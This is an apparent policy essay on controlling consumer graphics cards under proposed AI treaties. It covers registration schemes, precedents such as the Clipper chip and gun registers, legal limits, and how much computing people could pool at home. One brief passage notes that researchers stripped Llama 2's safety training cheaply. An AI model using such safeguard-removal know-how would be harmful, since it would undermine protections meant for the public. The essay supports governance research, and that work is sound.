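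Inspectors also cannot always tell from a wafer whether its chips are for consumer products. Nvidia uses the same silicon design in the RTX 5090 and in the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with 96 GB of memory. Makers often produce one design and permanently disable parts of it for cheaper products, so inspectors would need to follow chips through packaging and testing, up to the point where the maker fixes what each one can do. This is more work than counting wafers, but it still takes place in a few companies' plants and does not involve the chips' owners.

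Limits on new chips would not affect devices already sold, which people would take years to replace. Built-in control features have the same problem. Announcing the limits would also prompt people to stock up. Buying back the fastest old cards would be possible, but most of the sellers would be people who were never a risk.

Some critics of Plan A want to limit chip production itself. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter proposes destroying the most advanced chip factories and their equipment, arguing that governments control physical objects better than ideas and that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. One of the project's members replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 GPUs would then give a bigger advantage. Another participant would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips, which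 he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years.

Limiting consumer chips would only partly slow AI progress on consumer devices. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year and algorithms threefold, hardware accounts for less than a fifth of the combined progress (ln 1.3 ÷ ln 3.9 ≈ 0.19), and the rest would continue even if chips stopped improving.

Countries outside an agreement would also have a reason to supply the chips its members stop making. The MIRI draft and Plan A both include China, the most capable potential supplier. If China stayed out, restricted chips would soon be available from Chinese companies, which already design gaming cards and make chips good enough for them. China is also developing extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML now sells. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion cites reports that former ASML engineers finished a prototype in Shenzhen in 2025.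 It had not yet produced a working chip, which the government was aiming for by 2028.

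## Registering personal hardware

Regulators could also leave the chips as they are and record who has them. To enforce a rule on chip clusters, officials need to know who is collecting cards, and speed ceilings and production caps don't provide that information because they apply at the factory. Registration schemes vary in strictness, and the lightest hardly involve the owner.

### From shop records to licences

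The lightest form of registration requires shops or manufacturers to keep sales records and hand them over when officials ask. Under bulk reporting, sellers tell officials only about customers who buy more than a set amount. A register of owners lists every device with its current holder, and people have to report when they sell one. Licensing also requires owners to have permission, which officials can refuse or withdraw.

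Canada tried nearly all of these options with guns. An evaluation by the federal police (RCMP, 2010) gives the history. From 1892, anyone selling a pistol had to record the buyer's name, the date and identifying details of the gun. A register of handgun owners followed in 1934, but it was not centralised until 1951. From 1977 people needed a certificate to acquire any firearm, and a 1995 law required every owner to hold a licence and register every gun, including rifles and shotguns. Scattered records like those before 1951 would be a problem for chips, because a person who buys from ten shops stands out only if somebody combines the ten lists.

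The grades differ in what they would reveal about the four ways a personal device can become relevant to chip thresholds.

| Grade | One card becomes very fast | One owner collects many | Many owners pool theirs | Regulators lower the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | First buyer only | Visible if officials combine all shops' records | Not visible | Past buyers, many of whom have since sold |
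| Bulk reports | Not visible | Visible unless the buyer splits the orders | Not visible | Not visible for earlier, smaller orders |
| Register of owners | Current owner | Total per owner | A list of possible participants | Everyone now above the threshold |
| Licence to own | Current owner, whom officials can refuse | Total per owner, which officials can cap | As for a register, plus a penalty for those caught | Everyone above it, on new conditions |

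Licensing gives regulators little information that a register does not. Its extra value is in screening out dangerous applicants, which requires some way to identify them. Gun licensing can check for a record of violence, but there is no obvious equivalent that would predict illegal AI training.

### What the MIRI draft asks for

The MIRI draft's monitoring of chip sales above 1 H100-equivalent comes closest to bulk reporting. Under the draft, people may keep sets of chips below the cluster limit at home if they do not link them into a cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring or use them for prohibited training. Only declared clusters get a full register, which lists each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. Governments update the register at least every 90 days.

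Scher and colleagues do not propose registering every loose chip because they expect few to remain and they rely on other means of detection, such as whistleblower protections.

The expectation of few loose chips depends on another part of the draft, which has officials track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared cluster. Only chips from before the agreement would then be loose. Gaming cards, however, go to shops and then to homes. They would pass 1 H100-equivalent in about three years if they improved 30 percent a year, or in about eight if they improved at the 11 percent a year between Nvidia's last two top cards. After that, hundreds of thousands of loose chips could enter homes every year, so tracking chips to declared clusters is not a sound reason to expect few loose ones.

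The whistleblower argument is stronger, at least for organised cheating. A company that hides a cluster needs technicians and somebody to pay the bills, and any of them might reveal it, but a person with 38 cards in a garage may have no accomplices.

The draft's rules would also cause trouble for gamers if its definition of AI chips came to include fast gaming cards. The draft requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and approval by the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement. A broken chip counts as working until that agency certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. These rules are reasonable for a data center, but read literally, they would require a student selling an old gaming card online to get international approval. The drafters presumably do not want that, so they would have to exempt such cards or write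 lighter duties for them.

### How many innocent buyers a check would flag

Officials who collect names must then decide whom to investigate, and almost everyone on the list will be innocent. The market analyst Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, counts 11.2 million graphics cards shipped worldwide from July to September 2026. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* reports 12.5 million for the previous quarter, and the 10% increase implies about 11.4 million in the first. The total for the nine months is about 35 million, a rate of about 47 million a year.

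The rest of the sum is assumption. Say that 2 percent of these cards are fast enough to matter, and that each goes to a different buyer, which makes 940,000 buyers a year. Say that one buyer in 100,000, or about nine people, is collecting cards for forbidden training. Officials run a screening test that catches 90 percent of these people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If s is the share of guilty buyers, d the share of them that the test detects and f the false-alarm rate, the number of innocent people flagged for each real case is

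f × (1 − s) ÷ (d × s) = 0.01 × 0.99999 ÷ (0.9 × 0.00001) ≈ 1,100

Officials would flag about 9,400 innocent buyers a year to find eight or nine guilty ones. At one working day per check, this would occupy about 43 investigators, which governments could easily afford. The checks would be harder to justify to the 1,100 households that officials would question for each guilty buyer they found.

Wider registration increases the number of false positives for each real case found. If the same test covered all 47 million buyers of graphics cards and there were still only nine real cases, it would flag about 55,000 innocent people for each real case it found.

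Bulk reporting does much better because it flags people for having many cards, which is what makes the cards dangerous. Suppose one innocent buyer in a thousand buys enough to trigger a report, because they run an animation studio, a university lab or a repair shop. There would then be 940 reports a year and about 110 innocent buyers for each real case. A follow-up that clears 95 percent of the innocent buyers and misses a tenth of the real cases would reduce that to about six innocent buyers for each real case caught.

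Checking electricity use is one possible follow-up, and Scher and colleagues list power monitoring among the ways to find hidden chips. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s running day and night would use about 530 kWh a day, roughly as much as 18 average American homes. However, this check has to be independent of the first. An evader would defeat it by renting a workshop, where heavy power use is normal.

### Drones

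The United States began registering drones in December 2015, just before many people would get one for Christmas. The rule covers drones weighing more than 0.55 and less than 55 pounds. Hobbyists pay $5 online and put one registration number on all the drones they own, while businesses register each drone separately.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2015) expected Americans to buy 1.6 million hobby drones in 2015. Fortune (2017) reported more than 670,000 registrations a year later. In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the registration rule for hobbyists because a 2012 law barred the agency from regulating model aircraft. Congress restored the rule that December.

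By January 2021 more than two million owners had registered, according to the FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). An enclosed study by the National Academy of Public Administration estimated that 110,000 to 220,000 of 1.94 million drones, or 6 to 11 percent, were unregistered. Compliance with the $5 online registration was probably lower than this implies, because the study assumes that businesses register every drone. The agency had 400,000 commercial drones on its books in early 2020, although it had expected sales of more than 600,000 in 2016 alone.

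Registers also go out of date. The trade site sUAS News obtained government records and, in *Who's Monkeying With The Numbers Again?* (2020), counted about 541,000 drone registrations in compliance with the law, compared with the 1.55 million that the FAA advertised. This count overcorrects, because it includes only new registrations from 2018 and 2019 and omits older ones that were still valid. But in early 2021 the number of registered hobby drones fell by at least 60 percent, according to DroneXL's *Number of drone registrations with FAA plummets* (2021), presumably because registrations lapse after three years and most hobbyists had not renewed.

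The academy's most damaging finding was that the register failed at its main job of connecting a drone in the air with its owner. It also noted that a person with bad intentions can give false details or not register. The agency had once considered making shops register each buyer, but manufacturers and retailers thought that too onerous. The agency then proposed an electronic licence plate that each drone would broadcast in flight, and the academy suggested software locks to ground a drone until its owner confirmed registration. With a register of chips, officials might well also find that names alone are not enough and ask for cards that identify themselves.

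### Canada's long guns

Canada's firearms register was far more ambitious. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) gives a net cost of C$946 million up to March 2005 for licensing owners and registering guns together. Canada had 7.1 million registered firearms in 2006, according to the National Post's *RCMP's Canadian Firearms Program* (2012), so the program had cost about C$130 per gun. At that rate, registering a year's 940,000 fast cards would cost C$125 million. A later program could be cheaper, because much of the money went on building the system, including a second computer system that ran well over budget.

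The program estimated that almost 90 percent of gun owners had the required licence, then left the estimate out of its next annual report because the data were getting old. Nobody knew how many guns there were, and in a debate recorded by openparliament.ca, a minister who opposed the register pointed out that anyone could make a compliance rate look good by assuming a smaller total.

The records were also poor. To get more people to register before the deadline, the government accepted incomplete descriptions. When officials later checked almost 142,000 guns that changed hands, they had to correct the make of 12 percent and the serial number of 3 percent. About notices telling owners that a registration had been revoked, the records show that 23 percent could not be delivered.

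The RCMP's evaluation, however, found the register efficient and useful to the police, at a running cost of C$1.1 to 3.6 million a year, according to *RCMP report* in Maclean's. That is a tiny fraction of what the program cost to set up, though it probably covers only the long-gun part. Parliament still abolished the requirement to register ordinary rifles and shotguns, and the law took effect on 5 April 2012. The same day, according to the RCMP, a Quebec court ordered people in that province to keep registering.

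### Where computers differ

Graphics cards would be easier to register than guns in some ways. Three companies design nearly all of them, each card has a serial number, and the makers know how many they have sold, so officials could measure compliance in a way Canada could not with guns. Registration could also start before any gaming card passes 1 H100-equivalent, so that no cards above that line would already be in circulation. When Canada started, people already owned millions of rifles. Even among the 1.2 million handguns and other restricted weapons in an older register, owners had failed to re-register about half by the 2006 audit.

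Mistakes also matter less than in a gun registry, where a single missing gun can be used to kill somebody. One missing graphics card is harmless as long as the cluster limit stays near 16 H100-equivalents.

Resale is the biggest difficulty. Suppose that a tenth of all cards change hands every year and only half of the sellers report it. After five years the share of records that name the wrong owner is

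1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23 percent

Random errors of this sort would be tolerable, but a collector can exploit the same gap by buying used cards from strangers. The register would then list 38 cards in one garage as belonging to 38 different households.

The register would have to use an identity built into the chip itself, because the computing power is in the chip and a workshop can move it to a new circuit board with a different serial number. Graphics cards are also harder to control at the border than guns were, since a card fits in a suitcase and does not set off airport alarms. A national register would miss cards that people bring in from countries without a register.

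Finally, officials tend to notice when someone misuses a drone or gun, because a drone over an airport is visible and police recover guns at crime scenes. Someone who trains a forbidden model on a computer in a basement gives officials no similar reason to look up the computer's registration.

### Bulk purchases and household totals

The case for registration is strongest for large purchases of the fastest cards. American gun dealers already have a similar duty to report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days. Export officials have considered grading chip buyers by quantity. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft rule that would require American permission for almost all exports of AI chips. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the rule's lightest tier reportedly covered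 orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the government withdrew the draft before issuing it. A private collector's purchases would fall below the 1,000-chip limit.

A limit for homes would have to be a few H100-equivalents and apply to a household's total, because buyers could avoid a per-order limit by ordering one card at a time. Enforcing it would require shops to check buyers' identities and report sales to a common database. Regulators could apply these requirements only to cards above the US export threshold, such as the RTX 5090. The database could keep names sealed until a household passed the limit, so officials would not see the names of buyers who stayed under it.

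If the limit were 4 H100-equivalents, a quarter of a covered chip cluster, a household could own nine RTX 5090s without registering them. Anyone trying to collect more than 16 H100-equivalents from new cards would need at least five households to buy for them, and each extra person would be a potential witness. Registration above this limit would be cheap, inconvenience few people, and fill the gap the drafters left when they decided against a full register.

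It might not stay narrow for long. If regulators lower the cluster limit as algorithms improve, and the household limit remains a quarter of it, the household limit falls to the speed of a single RTX 5090 after

ln(4 ÷ 0.42) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2 years

at 3× progress a year, and after nine months at 20×. From then on every owner of a top gaming card would be above the limit, and bulk reporting would have turned into a register of owners, with its false alarms.

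Registration also fails to detect pooled training. If 500 people each lent one card to a joint training run, they would make up about one in 1,900 of the 940,000 buyers a year, and each would have a single card, like nearly everyone else on the register. Even a perfect register, with every resale reported, would show nothing unusual. Neither a lower limit nor a licence would help, because the offence is using the cards together.

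The MIRI draft deals with pooling elsewhere. In the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Article VIII restricts research into distributed training and into "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware." That could slow the development of new methods, but researchers have already published several that work.

A register could still help a little once officials had found a pool by other means. The FAA uses its drone register to warn owners not to fly near wildfires or major sporting events. Chip regulators could likewise write to every registered owner and name the software the pool uses. The letter would reach people who had lent a card without knowing what it was training, but also people who had joined on purpose.

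## Public acceptance and legal limits

Registers, licenses and built-in controls depend on owners accepting them and courts allowing them. Polls show that most Americans worry about AI, but people who worry about AI companies might not accept controls on their home computers, so politicians could misread these polls as permission to act.

### What pollsters have asked

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 (margin of error 2.9 points). Sixty-four percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence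 is developing too fast*).

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down. Eighty-six percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that delayed development.

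This support is all for limits on companies, and the public has little trust in anyone who might run a control scheme. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

In one poll that did ask about chips, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, surveyed 1,023 likely voters online in June 2026. The question, printed in full in AI Policy Institute (2026), described the Chip Security Act as a bill that would make exporters of advanced AI chips "add checks and report signs" that the chips were going to banned countries or users. Sixty percent supported it, including 68 percent of Republicans, 57 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of independents (AI Policy Institute, *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*). The question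 didn't mention location tracking, and the only targets it described were foreign, so people who supported the bill could still strongly oppose location tracking in a gaming card.

Poll results on AI policy can depend heavily on wording. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters that asked twice about banning a local data center. Support for the ban was 57 percent when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, and 38 percent when the alternative came with safeguards.

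No reported question from these polls covers whether people would accept monitoring, speed limits or licenses on their own computers. The nearest evidence is a YouGov survey about technology in general, in which 76 percent were concerned about its effect on government surveillance and 83 percent about its effect on personal privacy. Forty-one percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race, far below Quinnipiac's 73 percent, probably because Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than YouGov's "will cause the end".

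### Controls that failed and controls that nobody minded

In 1994, Time/CNN pollsters described the Clipper chip, a control built into a device, to 1,000 Americans, and 80 percent opposed it.

The White House had announced the chip in April 1993. It encrypted telephone calls, and the National Security Agency designed it so that the police could still listen. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies each held half of it. With legal authority, investigators could collect both halves and decrypt the calls. Nobody had to buy the chip, but the government hoped that its own purchases would make it the standard. Then in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around it. The chip sent a field of data with every call so that the police could identify the key, and the receiving chip checked that field with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try random fields until one passed,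 which took on average

2^16 = 65,536 attempts

and the call then stayed encrypted while the police had nothing to work with. By 1996 the project was dead.

In January 1999 Intel announced that its new Pentium III processor would have a serial number that software could read. The number was meant to help online shops check who was buying and companies keep track of their computers. It did not slow the computer or let anyone control it, but privacy groups called for a boycott within days under the slogan "Big Brother Inside". Intel agreed to ship the chip with the number switched off, though a German computer magazine soon showed that software could switch it back on. The Pentium 4, released in 2000, had no serial number.

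Meanwhile, color laser printers were more intrusive. Many print tiny yellow dots on every page that encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time. Manufacturers added the dots to help governments trace counterfeit money and did not tell their customers. The press reported on the practice in 2004, and a year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the dots of one Xerox model. Manufacturers faced no serious boycott. Many copiers also will not copy banknotes, partly because they detect a pattern of small rings that central banks print on them.

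| Control | Did buyers know? | Who could use it? | What lawful users lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Yes, from the start | Police, through two agencies | Certainty that calls were private | Dead by 1996 |
| Pentium III serial number | Yes, from the start | Any program that read it | Some anonymity online | Off by default, then gone |
| Yellow printer dots | No, until 2004 | Investigators holding a page | Anonymous printing | Still in use |
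| Banknote detection | Few did | Nobody; it works inside the machine | Almost nothing | Still in use |

Secrecy helped the printer dots gain acceptance, but they stayed in use even after they were discovered. People mostly don't print things they need to hide. The banknote check also gives nobody outside the machine control over it. A newer example suggests that people will accept even a unique identifier like the Pentium III's when it does something for the owner. Since 2021 Microsoft has required a security chip called a TPM for Windows 11, and every TPM contains a unique key. The TPM protects passwords and encrypted disks, and most complaints were about older computers that did not qualify.

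A tool-only regime could not copy Clipper's secrecy. People can obey its thresholds only if they are public, and if someone found a hidden tracker in gaming cards, the discovery would confirm what critics had predicted. The regime could copy Clipper's other features, though not every tool would. A speed ceiling, or a card sold without matrix units, gives nobody a key, although players would notice the loss in their games. An expiring license is much closer to Clipper because an authority outside the home decides whether the device keeps working.

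Banknotes were also easy for copiers to detect because central banks could print a recognisable mark on them. In early 2026, officials and legislators in New York, Washington State and California proposed rules requiring 3D printers to check designs and refuse to print gun parts, which carry no such mark. A short tube or bracket may belong to a weapon or a bicycle, users can change the shape slightly or print it in pieces, and many hobbyists run open firmware that they can rewrite. A chip would have the same difficulty telling forbidden training from games and permitted AI, and every wrong refusal would affect a lawful user.

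### Nvidia, Beijing and the question of whose switch it is

Governments that buy chips react to possible backdoors much as the Clipper chip's opponents did. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post denying any such feature and arguing against ever adding one. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the post's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

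Nvidia's Reber argued that a hardware switch outside the owner's control would give hackers and hostile states a single weakness to attack, and he cited the Clipper chip as the lesson of the 1990s. He did not object to features such as finding or wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses them. Nvidia had a commercial motive, since it had sales in China to protect. It had also sold gaming cards with a mining limiter in 2021, so it does not object to every restriction. But the limiter gave nobody a remote switch, and on this point the company's argument is consistent with the older cases.

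The CAIS Action Fund answers that it does not want kill switches either and supports only location checks. That may not satisfy foreign customers. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as tracking-free, and *Chip Wall* (Shao 2026), a law journal note, also criticises mandatory location tracking in exported chips. If China joined a tool-only regime, its companies would lose that selling point, but its government would still have to trust American chips that accept outside commands. Shared control, in which several governments must sign each license, is meant to solve this by protecting governments from one another. Individual users, such as a gamer in Ohio, gain less from it because all the signatories are governments.

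### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to limit the regulation of computing in advance. Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* traces it to a 2023 law by the same state senator, Daniel Zolnikov, which protected Bitcoin miners. Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." Courts call this standard strict scrutiny, and few restrictions survive it. The act defines computational resources very broadly, covering hardware, software, algorithms, sensors and networks.

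The law defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the state cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples: risk plans for critical infrastructure that AI controls, action against fraud, protection from deepfakes, and nuisances caused by data centers. The list is open, so a state could argue that it covers preventing a catastrophic AI. It would be harder to show that no milder rule would work. While the cluster limit stands at 16 H100-equivalents, a license requirement for a single gaming card would almost certainly fail this test, because a rule on large collections of chips would be enough. If one card became enough to train a dangerous model, the same requirement might pass.

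The wording "for lawful purposes" leaves a loophole. If the state made large training runs illegal, it could argue that owning hardware for them was no longer lawful, so the act did not apply. A court would probably resist that reading, since it would exempt any ban from the act.

The bill was also a small setback for built-in switches. Its amended title shows that an earlier version required shutdown capabilities for critical infrastructure run by AI. The legislature replaced that requirement with a risk management policy.

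Other states have moved more slowly. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which promotes these laws, list bills in Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire but no second state that has enacted one. New Hampshire's House killed a constitutional amendment, and a later bill went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* lists no vote by the full House.

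The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* differs from Montana's text in ways that matter for chips. It expressly covers possession and permit requirements, so a state agency could not create its own license requirement for graphics cards. But its definition of a state agency excludes the General Assembly, so the legislature could pass a licensing law itself, as long as it also authorized agencies to enforce it.

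Supporters of right-to-compute laws have home hardware in mind. Barkley and Chinault give the example of a family that needs special approval because its home server is too powerful, which they call an infringement. They would regulate harmful conduct instead of computing capacity. That works when the harm follows visibly from the conduct, as with fraud. A regime that regulates only the hardware relies on capacity because officials probably won't see the conduct. Gizmodo reports critics' view that the laws could mainly help large corporations by restricting states and towns. It also notes that Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts laws for state legislators. ALEC says the approach moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government.

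How much would these laws stop?

| Option | If Montana imposed it | If Congress imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt consumer cards | No conflict | No conflict |
| Controls built into chips | Strict scrutiny | Montana's law does not apply |
| Speed ceilings and taxes | Probably strict scrutiny | Montana's law does not apply |
| Sales records and registers | Unclear, since recording a purchase doesn't prevent it | Montana's law does not apply |
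| License to own | Strict scrutiny, probably fatal today | Montana's law does not apply |

Montana's act binds only state and local government and expressly leaves federal law unchanged, so a national regime could still go ahead. But the federal government could not count on states to help run it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order local police to run background checks on handgun buyers. A federal register of graphics cards would therefore need federal staff wherever states refused to help.

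### What the US Constitution and German law allow

Congress probably has the power to regulate a computer that never leaves its owner's home. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because all such growing together could affect the national market. The argument for regulating home computers would be similar, since many graphics cards together may be harmful even though one is not.

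The First Amendment is probably a weak obstacle to a cap on model training, though no court has tested this. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government was regulating what the program did. Courts would presumably treat a cap on training the same way. A chip surcharge should apply to everyone who buys fast hardware, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell mainly on a few large newspapers.

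The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, gives the home its strongest protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police pointed a heat sensor at a house from the street to look for lamps used to grow marijuana, and the Supreme Court held that they needed a warrant. Police would also need a warrant to look for the heat of 38 graphics cards this way. Electricity records are nearly as sensitive. In 2018, a federal appeals court decided that the city of Naperville, Illinois, was searching homes when it read smart meters every 15 minutes. The court allowed the practice because the city was running its power grid and not looking for crimes, a justification that would not apply to a search for hidden chips.

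Reports sent by the chip itself would raise a more serious privacy problem than shop records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of phone location records, even though the phone company already held them. A log of everything a home computer has calculated looks at least as private. Shop records are easier to obtain. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, but only because hotels had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first.

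A registration requirement can conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. In 1968 the Supreme Court reversed Miles Haynes's conviction for possessing an unregistered firearm because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. If a law banned undeclared clusters and then punished their owners for not registering the chips, only the guilty owners could use this defense. Congress fixed the gun law by putting the duty to register on makers and sellers and by barring the use of registration data against the person registering. A chip law could include both provisions from the start.

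German law is stricter about the device itself. In February 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a North Rhine-Westphalia law that let the state's intelligence service secretly search computers over the internet. The court derived a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems from the constitution. The state may still break into a computer, but it needs a judge's order and concrete signs of danger to an overriding interest, such as life, liberty or the foundations of human existence. An uncontrolled superintelligence would easily count as such a danger, but one more graphics card in an apartment would not be a concrete sign of it, so constant reporting from every home would be very hard to defend.

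The EU's Court of Justice has also repeatedly rejected rules that make phone companies keep records on all their customers, though it allows them for limited periods when a state faces a serious threat to national security. Bulk reporting would fit these rulings better than a register of all owners.

### Prescription drugs or a panopticon

Outside the courts, the loudest argument has been about Plan A, the proposal to slow AI through joint American and Chinese control of AI chips. Critics called it Orwellian and a "global panopticon". Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects the exchanges. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam granted that the planners meant to prevent authoritarianism, but thought their proposals violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments and were themselves likely to lead to authoritarianism. Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger,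 would not sacrifice property rights or hand power to new institutions without a very clear view of both the risks and the solutions.

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that people should look at what the rules require. Chip factories, data centers and companies that buy AI chips would register and accept inspections. He compares the factory rules to those for medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance, with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but have not produced a police state. He guesses that the chip industry's regulatory burden would rise from about average among American industries to about the 95th percentile. He adds that in January 2026 the US government imposed customer checks and laboratory tests on some chip exports and hardly anyone complained.

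This is convincing for factories and data centers. A data center has a compliance department, and an inspector can count its chips without affecting anyone's private life. Naam's charge is much too strong if it concerns only these rules.

The comparison with drugs supports having shops record who buys the fastest cards, and perhaps a household limit. Xanax rules cover buyers as well as factories. A patient needs a prescription, and the pharmacy records the sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. American courts accept such records. In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a New York database of everyone who received certain dangerous drugs, partly because the state guarded the data well.

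Pharmacy records are useful because regulators can learn most of what they want to know from the amount sold, without tracking what buyers do with the pills at home. A graphics card bought for games and one bought for a forbidden training run look identical at the point of sale, so someone has to learn what the card is doing to tell them apart. The better comparison is then the ban on cocaine, which Alexander uses as an example of bad regulation. He notes that it brought no-knock raids, street searches and drug-sniffing dogs. Those measures came from trying to control what people carry and keep at home.

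Alexander is not defending the monitoring of home computers, and Plan A is meant to end before it would be needed. A tool-only regime has no end date, so as its limits tighten toward single gaming cards, his reply covers less and less of what the regime would have to do. Even the MIRI drafters, who want the stricter regime, object to monitoring home computers.

How much intrusion seems justified depends mostly on how dangerous people expect AI to become, a point that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, makes in Zvi's collection. He finds the critics' position sensible if AI is a normal technology and senseless if superintelligence is likely by 2030, and he doesn't know which is true. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a super-pandemic, after which everyone would take a slowdown more seriously. Both sides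 could sign, since critics expect the triggers never to happen and worriers expect that they will.

A conditional limit might make controls on home hardware easier to accept. A legislature could pass a household limit now that takes effect only when a government laboratory has trained a model with a specified dangerous ability on, say, four H100-equivalents. Zvi doubts that anyone would honor such a bargain, since AI has already passed several supposed red lines with little reaction. Waiting would also make the register of owners harder to compile, because by the time the laboratory succeeded, millions of people would already have the cards at home, bought without giving their names.

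## Accepting some leakage

A government may decide to leave home computers alone because it finds controls on them too unpopular, too easy to evade or too hard to defend in court. Leakage is the AI computing that a regime knowingly leaves unmonitored, and every proposal accepts some. The MIRI draft, for example, does not require owners to declare sets of chips up to 16 H100-equivalents, and better training methods make that allowance riskier over time.

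Scher and colleagues note that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union then moved their tests underground and continued for almost thirty years. People move forbidden activity to wherever the rules do not reach, so a training cap would make unmonitored computing more valuable.

The case for tolerating home computing rests on four claims: one home can do little training; a pool of many homes is inefficient and hard to hide; monitored developers have far more computing power, so they stay ahead and can defend everyone else; and training methods improve too slowly for a single home to become enough. The first two claims can be checked with arithmetic, but the last two are forecasts.

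### What one home can do

One RTX 5090 running continuously at half its peak speed would need 76 years to reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and eight of them would need more than nine years. Training a large model from scratch at home is therefore not feasible with today's methods.

People can easily run AI models at home because some developers publish their models' trained weights for anyone to download. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a top gaming card could run these open-weight models at a level that matched the world's best models from six to twelve months earlier. If that gap has held, a home computer with such a card can now run models as good as the best available at some point between December 2025 and June 2026.

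People can also use models too big for one card. With BigScience's *Petals*, each person loads part of a model and joins a network of people who hold the rest. It offers Llama 3.1 with up to 405 billion weights, and it can run models or fine-tune them (train them further on new data). It runs a model with 70 billion weights at up to about six tokens a second, which is fast enough for a chat. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a similar tool for people or companies that want to combine the machines they already own.

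The main weakness of the claim about single homes is that people can build on weights that developers have already released, which a training cap does not affect. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that governments cannot stop people from using the ones with public weights. They instead propose a separate ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP.

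That lower ban is much easier to break in secret. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 73 days to reach 10^23. Thirty-seven RTX 5090s, one fewer than a covered chip cluster, would take 75 days to reach 10^23 FLOP. Removing a model's safety training takes far less computing. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of it from Meta's Llama 2 for under $200.

The claim holds only as long as no model with public weights is dangerous in itself. Once one is, home computers matter as much as data centers. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough that using them would significantly speed up the creation of superintelligence, but that judgment is now more than a year old.

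### What ten thousand homes can do

Suppose that 10,000 people each lend an RTX 5090, which is 0.42 H100-equivalents, to one training run. Each card runs in FP8 at half its peak of 838 TFLOP/s, and slow home connections waste four-fifths of the result, a fivefold loss. Together the cards manage

10,000 × 838 × 10^12 × 0.5 ÷ 5 ≈ 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s

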